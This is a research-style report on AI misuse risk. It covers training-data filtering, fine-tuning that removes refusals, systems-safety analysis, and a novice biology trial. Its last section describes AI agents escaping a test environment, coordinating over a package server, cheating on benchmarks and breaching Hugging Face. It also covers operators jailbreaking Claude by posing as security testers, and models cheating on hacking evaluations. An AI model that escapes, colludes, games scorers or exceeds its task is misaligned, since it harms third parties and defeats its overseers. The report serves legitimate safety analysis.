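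The models had a lot of help in the test because someone had already found the right paper and the answer was in a single paragraph. A real project would involve many documents, and somebody would have to know what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search tool could read the page without the model, so a model that only repeats what it retrieves may add little danger.

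*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, points out that retrieval still weakens any assurance based on training data alone. O'Brien and colleagues see a use for retrieval in closed-weight models, where a company could filter the training data and connect the model to a specialist library only when a trusted user needs it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to add dangerous capability to a strong model, as the company prepared to release the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train a finished model further but could not build one from scratch.

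Researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. The researchers then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a browser and a command line.

The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one that asked for long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although some of its training data targeted that weakness.

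Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. Compared with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but on most of OpenAI's tests at least one of the others came close.

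OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. But OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably understates what the other open-weight models could do. Correcting for that would make the release look less significant.

Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its score on unseen professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, neither model succeeded without hints. Other methods, such as generating several possible next steps and having the model pick the best, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each, using a formula that accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail in the same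 way.

Ending the refusals and adding the browser produced most of the gain in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and 74% of the time the fine-tuned version did not try to use the browser. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as waiting on slow commands, mishandling its tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks with tools, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred hacking challenges added little.

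However, they used simple scaffolds, and they cite other work in which a main agent that delegates tasks to other agents did better. The small gain is therefore evidence about fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much a scaffold like ARTEMIS could have added.

### Knowledge and skill

Together, the two studies suggest a distinction between knowledge and skill. Knowledge here is anything people have written down, which a scaffold can find and give to the model. Skill is what the model does with that information, such as choosing an approach or noticing that a command has stalled. Adding one paragraph to the prompt made up for missing knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, but a large budget did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking skill.

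O'Brien and colleagues contrast knowledge with propensities, such as a willingness to write abusive text. They suspect that filtering training data works only against knowledge, because writing abuse takes no rare facts. To test this, they attacked two models with 1.7 billion weights, one of which other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and examples in the prompt misled it more easily.

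The distinction between knowledge and skill also applies in both fields. Biologists with doctorates based one of OpenAI's biology tests on procedures they had carried out themselves and that do not appear online. The model could not look these procedures up with a browser, which may partly explain why it still did worse than the experts on laboratory problems.

Hacking depends partly on knowledge. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its challenges, to keep the test meaningful. But someone attacking a publicly known flaw could look up the published fix or even a finished exploit, so the 4% success rate with the browser probably understates how much retrieval could help such an attacker.

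Scaffolds can also supply some skill, but only where someone can write the method down. Stronger models wrote scaffolds that did this for GPT-5.4-mini. In exploit development, Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold, which suggests that nobody had yet written down most of the skill involved.

Open-book success also depends on skill. The filtered models could read and reason about an unfamiliar abstract only after training on billions of ordinary documents. Supplied knowledge should therefore help a stronger model more, but *Deep Ignorance* did not test this, because all its models were the same size.

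### How well does filtering hold up?

A filter has to be thorough to make a difference. OpenAI removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It did not halve that text for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues found that the two models did about equally well in biology once refusals had been trained away in both. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that half the biology text can teach a model most of what these tests measure.

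*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. Filtering cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the lead over random guessing on multiple-choice questions by 42%. The tests used different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but both filters left more than half of the models' lead intact.

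Removing individual words and phrases from training documents may work better than deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest, trained without the medical tokens, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with one 7,000th of the compute. When whole documents were deleted instead, the figure was about one 30th. This measure is the compute-equivalent gain in reverse and has the same weaknesses.

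Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, so filtering delayed recovery but did not prevent it. For the largest models, reversing token removal took 13 times as much text as reversing unlearning, while reversing document deletion took only 1.5 times as much. The latter is far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also deleted whole documents, although the two studies used different subjects and compared filtering with different safeguards. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

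They warn that filtering could help less in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through or from a few that a search tool supplies. If so, the open-book result would apply to more than simple questions. They also concede that their filter removes text related to medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would remove any text that improves the dangerous capability, possibly including text that does not look medical.

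*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that filtering every harmful document out of the training data does not show that a model would be slow to learn the same material later. The weights would carry no information about those particular documents, but harmless data can teach the model much of what the harmful task requires.

The paper supports this with an experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Changing some of an unfiltered model's weights, without further training or any effect on its outputs, made it slower to fine-tune than a filtered model. Some of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore come from how the weights happened to be arranged when the attack began. If so, a more skilful attacker might rearrange them first and recover the knowledge sooner. The criticism does not change the finding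 that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models before the attack.

Harmless data matters even more for skill than for knowledge. If Mythos Preview's hacking ability emerged from general improvements, as Anthropic says, filtering hacking texts out of its training data would probably not have prevented it.

Developers could also combine filtering with training meant to keep the knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing false biology texts into the last stage of training, but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering. On several tests, the false texts raised the filtered models' scores. The method in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) was more successful. It repeatedly adjusted the weights during pretraining on filtered data to make the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion weights, it then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning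 text to match the unfiltered model on medical papers as it did after filtering alone. The suppression also made the model somewhat worse on the text it was meant to learn, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

All of these methods need a way to identify the unwanted text, which is difficult at the scale of pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network during training, then deleting that part. This tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, it also gives the developer two models, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

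These experiments mostly measure how well a model predicts text or answers questions, so they test the knowledge side of the distinction. A harder test would give a filtered model a library, a good scaffold and a long practical task, and compare it with an unfiltered model in the same scaffold. If the filtered model caught up, the missing knowledge would matter little to anyone able to build such a system. If it fell behind, the reason could be that some knowledge is useful only when a model has absorbed it in training and, like an expert, can recognise what is relevant without looking it up.

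Outsiders also know little about companies' filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific and lists filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal information. The model's developers leave the detection of individual harms to future training data.

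## Is hazard a property of the model or of the whole system?

Filtering dangerous biology out of a model protects people only if the model's knowledge would have made an attack easier. The filter changes little if the hard part is something else, such as laboratory skill or getting materials. Safety engineers have argued over a similar question for decades, because an accident can come from a faulty part or from the way sound parts work together.

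### Accidents in which no part breaks

Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that people confuse safety with reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which can happen even when every part is reliable. Leveson told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". For example, a driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes worked. A chemical plant can also make its product reliably while releasing poison into the area around it.

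Her book describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who normally closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who was supposed to check them, had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light showed their position. Zeebrugge's loading ramp was too low for the ship at high tide, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The car deck had no dividers to stop water from running to one side. A sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open.

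The people who designed the ship and the harbour, planned the traffic and ran the vessel made sensible decisions with the information they had, but none of them knew how their decisions would combine. Leveson concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property".

She also distrusts the search for a single root cause, because investigators tend to stop at whatever is familiar, fixable or politically convenient. In 1972, a DC-10's cargo door opened during a flight over Ontario, and the aircraft lost part of its cabin floor. The manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, although government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changing the design. Anyone who asks whether a model or its scaffold caused a successful cyberattack faces a similar choice. If the attack needed both, the facts give no reason to call one of them the cause,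 just as the invented scores earlier gave no reason to prefer one way of dividing the credit.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the unit that measures a rocket's position and movement, and one of its functions was to align the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it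 so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The accident then happened in four steps:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number that the alignment function calculated from this speed became much larger than the engineers had expected.
2. The software tried to convert the number to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they thought it would stay well within the limit, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%.
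3. The conversion failed and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any error of this kind. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

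The unit's supplier had followed the specification. The companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of that specification, so rigorous tests of the unit did not cover it. A simulation of the whole rocket could have exposed the problem, but the project used a software substitute for the unit, partly because the real one had already passed its tests. The Board later ran the software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised tests with real equipment and real flight paths.

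The Ariane 5 accident is often used to show why parts need testing together, but the Board also blamed design errors in the software itself. The 16-bit limit had been in the code on every Ariane 4 flight, but that rocket never flew in a way that reached it. Latent capability is similar, because training determines what a set of weights could do with a given scaffold, and deployment choices determine whether anyone builds that scaffold. The two cases differ in how the harm could be prevented, because Ariane's engineers knew the new flight path and could have tested for it, while the developer of an open-weight model does not know what other people will build.

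### Hazard analysis with STPA

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers who take this approach ask what could lead people and machines to take a dangerous action, as well as which parts could break. A presentation published by INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, defines a hazard as a state of a system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. An open bow door is a hazard by this definition, and the sister ship survived because the conditions were milder.

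System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding hazards and their causes. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to use it on real projects, and Thomas (2020) gives its four steps:

1. Define the purpose. The analysts choose the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings.
2. Model the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
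3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning instructions that would be dangerous in some circumstances.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

In an example from Thomas (2024), a spacecraft's legs vibrate as they unfold during a landing. The vibration triggers the touchdown signal, so the computer records the craft as on the ground and switches off the thrusters in mid-air, and the lander crashes. Replacing every part with a more reliable one would not prevent this.

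The same method works for an AI agent. Suppose a company uses one to look for weaknesses in its own servers, and the loss to prevent is damage to someone else's computer. The unsafe control action is to run an exploit against an address the company does not own. The agent might do this because an employee gave it an old list of addresses, because the scaffold dropped the list when it summarised a long conversation, or because the model ignored the list. Better training might fix the model's behaviour, but it would not correct the employee's list. A firewall that blocks every other address would prevent the damage in all three cases.

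This kind of analysis suits an organisation that runs the system and wants it to be safe. It is less useful against an attacker who downloads a model and builds a private scaffold, because nobody who wants that system to be safe controls it. The developer could widen the system boundary to include email providers, laboratories and software users, but would then control few of the protections.

### What a model cannot see

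Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, brought the systems view to AI misuse in March 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* attacks the assumption behind much of the testing that companies do before a release, and behind rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an output causes harm depends on how and where someone uses it.
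2. The user chooses what the model sees, and can leave out anything that would reveal a harmful purpose.
3. The model therefore lacks the information it needs to decide correctly. If its developer trains it to be strict, it will refuse innocent requests, and if the developer trains it to be lenient, it will help with harmful ones.
4. The main defences against misuse must therefore lie outside the model.

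Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that persuades someone to click a link or open an attachment. The email might mention an approaching work deadline, as ordinary emails do. The malicious part is the linked page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which have improved over a couple of decades.

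Disinformation follows the same pattern. They cite research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

They make a similar case about biological weapons, arguing that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the result. Most of the questions involved are about general biology, so the only way to guarantee that a model wouldn't help would be to have it refuse all bioengineering questions.

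Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also listed sexual images made without a person's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They still think it is reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because that restricts innocent users much less than blocking all emails would.

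"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" is less hostile to measuring capabilities than its title suggests. Because every model can be misused, Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to find out what attackers can now achieve rather than whether misuse is possible, which may mean building better attack systems around the models. This is a version of the elicitation problem, and they doubt that developers will handle it well, since a developer that builds a powerful attack system may find a danger it cannot fix and would then have to admit it.

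Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepts a number of the essay's points but rejects its general claim. He argues that some protections make most sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

O'Keefe is concerned with where to put the protection, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what makes an output harmful. Harm can depend entirely on context while the model remains a good place to prevent it. In the essay's example of nude images, consent is a matter of context, yet Narayanan and Kapoor endorse a block in the model.

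### Two traditions of safety assessment

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares "upstream" safety, in which developers assess their general models, with the older practice of "downstream" safety, which means assessing a product where people will use it.

| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| What people assess | A model's general abilities, such as hacking | One system in one setting |
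| How they look for risk | Benchmarks and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | Analysis of hazards and the failures that could combine to cause them |
| Main protections | Further training, and filters on what goes into the model | Backups of a different design, and very dependable critical parts |

For example, the same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in different settings. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach it.

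Car makers have a procedure for assessing a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice, even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor for each wheel, a motor for each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back, and the engineers had to analyse every arrangement. A developer that releases a general-purpose model faces the same task with far more arrangements. Evaluators who measure latent capability try to deal with this by looking for the most dangerous arrangement.

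In downstream terms, the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are not hazards, because an ability such as acting autonomously could be harmful, harmless or useful. McDermid and colleagues suggest treating them as what aircraft engineers call particular risks, single events with far-reaching consequences. If an engine bursts, for instance, the fragments can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines. Designers study this risk separately because its effects spread through so much of the aircraft.

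To connect the two traditions, McDermid and colleagues propose that developers describe the general ways a model fails, and that engineers then work out what each would mean in a particular product. For example, a model may do worse on material unlike its training data, so the maker of a self-driving car would ask whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to cause an unsafe manoeuvre. They also warn against using one AI model to guard another if both learned from the same data, because both may fail in the same way, as Ariane's two identical units did. They describe the connection between the traditions as a subject for research and have not tested it. It also works better for accidents than for misuse, because engineers won't have a description of the product an attacker builds.

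### Abilities that are dangerous in almost any hands

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for tasks like writing emails, because almost everyone who asks for one is innocent, and defenders have several chances to stop a fraud after the email is written. It is weaker if few innocent people need the ability, or if the attacker has little left to do. Detailed help with making a pathogen spread more easily has few legitimate users. A working exploit has many, including security teams, but it leaves an attacker with almost nothing more to do.

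Leveson's approach allows action on a component in such cases. She observes that the surest protection against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb is not to build one. Similarly, for a few abilities, someone studying the whole system might find that the best protection is to leave them out of the model.

The argument from missing context also counts mainly against relying on refusals. A model has to judge a request before it can refuse correctly, but a model that never learned a subject cannot help with it, whatever the user's purpose. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering training data need not make a model worse in general, so preventing help with weapons need not mean refusing all bioengineering requests. However, filtering removes the knowledge for every user, and retrieval can restore much of it.

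Agents also weaken the argument because they usually see more than a model that writes one email. An agent that breaks into a network reads the target's files and runs commands on its computers, so it has plenty of evidence about what it is doing. It may still not know whether the owner has given permission. The models that refused to test the university network were mistaken, since the test was legitimate, and Claude Fable 5 was also mistaken to refuse the Cybench challenges. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted such false alarms, though the danger in this field is real.

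They suggest that a company hosting a model can deal with some of this by examining an account's behaviour over hundreds of requests, which reveals more than any single request. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. It therefore matters more that open-weight models lack dangerous abilities, even if the harm always depends on who uses them.

### Novices in a laboratory

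A randomized trial can test the claim that laboratory work is the hard part of biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Everyone had internet access, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each.

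The participants had goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone.

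The best models at the time outscored experts on written biology tests, but in this setting that knowledge did not enable novices to do the work, which is what the systems view would predict. Part of the reason, though, was the models themselves, which in the DNA task often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

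The trial cannot rule out a useful effect from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

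More detailed results also point to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor had named growing cells as one of the hard parts of making a weapon, but it was the easiest of the three central tasks and the one where AI seemed to help most.

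The trial varied access to AI but not the scaffold, and kept the laboratory, tasks and working hours the same. Participants mostly asked questions and uploaded photographs, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be taken as an estimate of the worst case, or of what AI could do with additional scaffolding, such as software that automates laboratory work. They mention that a newer biology system, Biomni Lab, makes fewer errors in analysing sequences, the weakness that held back the DNA task. The models are also old. The newest in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in its last weeks.

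Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to complete a whole project. Someone working alone would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and the trial did not measure whether AI would help with that.

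## What did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 depend on?

The laboratory trial used harmless materials, and most of the hacking experiments used simulated targets or owners who had given permission. In three recent cases, AI agents broke into organisations that had not given permission. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude for espionage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Anthropic's models attacked three organisations during tests that Anthropic thought had no internet connection.

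Most of the facts come from the companies whose models were involved: Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also examines the Hugging Face incident. Its writers come from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

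| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Misconfigured tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, version not named | An internal OpenAI research model (about 95% of the attacking agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model |
| Tools and network | Claude Code, standard hacking tools, the open internet | Command line, Python, browser and a shared package server, with no intended route to the open internet | Test machines with an internet connection the testers did not know about |
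| Agents | Groups of sub-agents working on several targets at once | About 1,200 on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack | Six runs, with no reported contact between them |
| Safeguards | Safety training and misuse detection on | Cyber classifiers, production prompt and automatic review off | Safety training on, classifiers and misuse monitoring off |
| People | Chose the targets and approved the main steps | Launched the tests and missed early warnings | Told the model it had no internet access and did not check |

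Nobody has rerun these incidents with another model or another set-up, so any claim about what would have happened otherwise is an inference from the details of each case and the experiments described earlier.

### The espionage campaign

GTG-1002's operators entered a target, and their scaffold had Claude divide the attack into small technical tasks for sub-agents. The scaffold also recorded progress, so an attack could continue over several days. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the group's own engineering went mainly into connecting them to Claude.

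Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed and volume of the requests, which outsiders cannot check. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

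The operators got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each small job looked legitimate by itself, which is the missing-context problem Narayanan and Kapoor described. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts it found over the next ten days. It could not have done this if the group had used an open-weight model.

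The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

An older model in this scaffold would probably have needed much more human help. The agents of 2023 struggled with tasks as simple as creating a Bitcoin wallet, and would hardly have got beyond the first scans. The evidence that models only a few months older would have needed more help is weaker. Anthropic contrasts the campaign with one it found in June 2025, in which people directed the operations throughout, but the attackers and software were different. Anthropic does not name the version of Claude that GTG-1002 used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from new weights.

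With the same model in a chat window, the operators could still have asked for advice and code, but they would have had to run every command themselves, whereas the system made several requests per second at its peak. The group would probably have attacked far fewer organisations at once, though it might still have broken into some. Anthropic concludes that hacking capability increasingly comes from orchestrating common tools. That fits how GTG-1002 built its system, but the orchestration was useful only because the model could interpret each result and choose a sensible next step.

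### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 repaired flaws on which Mythos Preview had outscored Opus 4.6. Each agent was meant to work alone. Some had enough run-time compute to continue for days, and OpenAI says some had far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents that got stuck began to look for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another on the server that supplied their software packages. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

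Agents then used previously unknown flaws in the package server to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed and combined them with flaws in the company's systems to gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. According to Wijk and colleagues, they were mainly looking for information about how ExploitGym was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as a solution, but they assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have passed by submitting what they had.

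Communication made the attack much stronger. Agents posted passwords and working techniques on the board, and others reproduced and extended them. One agent took on a coordinating role and assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even over a long run. The group gained this advantage by combining partial successes, and here the agents built that part of the scaffold themselves.

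OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June, following a security alert, they found agents using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They rebuilt it and, on 7 July, resumed the tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

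The model's weights were also part of the cause. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI later reviewed the training, it found that some tasks had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that this behaviour had become more common during one training run.

An older model would probably also have tried to cheat on the impossible tasks, but escaping required finding new flaws in the package server. GPT-5, which solved none of OpenAI's five simulated networks without help, would probably not have escaped. A less capable model could still have escaped too once others had found the way out. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an exploit that the research model's agents had developed, and another used a password from the board.

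Sol is the closest comparison available within the incident, since it ran on the same benchmark in the same week. Wijk and colleagues selected 1,196 transcripts in which agents had used the board, and 122 of these came from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of the roughly 700 attackers, about 30% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% for the research model. These figures are rough, and the two groups may have had different budgets or run at different times, so the research model's training is only one possible explanation for the difference.

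The same research model would probably not have reached Hugging Face without the package server. On 9 July, one of its agents took control of the machine hosting its test environment and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out through the package server instead. Removing the server would also have removed the message board. But a model that can find unknown flaws in one service might also find them in its replacement.

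### An internet connection nobody knew about

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments, had left a connection open.

In four of the runs, the fictional company that Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour. Anthropic's internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

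These attacks depended more on the open connection than on the strength of the model. They all relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unprotected pages, so an older model with the same open connection could probably have carried out at least some of them. GPT-5 was already breaking into real websites in XBOW's scaffold in August 2025, with the owners' permission. Without the open connection, the six break-ins would almost certainly not have happened, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had deliberately tried to escape.

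The models behaved differently when they saw evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning and continued in all four runs. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

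Anthropic calls the incidents closer to a scaffold and operational failure than a failure of the model. The false prompt and the open connection support this reading, though it also suits Anthropic, which contrasts its case with OpenAI's. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went too far by publishing its package, whatever the model had concluded about its surroundings. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI blamed its own incident as much on the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend) as on security.

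### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it achieves when it tries, and its propensity is how often it does something without being asked. GTG-1002's operators supplied the intention, so they needed a capable model they could persuade to comply. Nobody asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so that incident required both the capability and the propensity. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

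The scaffold can greatly change a model's tendencies. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym. With the scaffold and system prompt from Codex, the rate could be less than 1% of the rate with the lighter prompts used in research. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they did not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the rest of the scaffold.

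This result is more reassuring for customers than for potential victims of deliberate misuse. An attacker who controls the scaffold can leave out the prompt that discourages attacks and tell the model to attack instead. The model's capability then matters far more than its default behavior.

Training affects tendencies too. AISI measured how often models tried to cheat on its hacking tests without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The table shows those rates beside the same models' results on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

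| Model | Expert-level tasks passed | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 14.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 7.8% |

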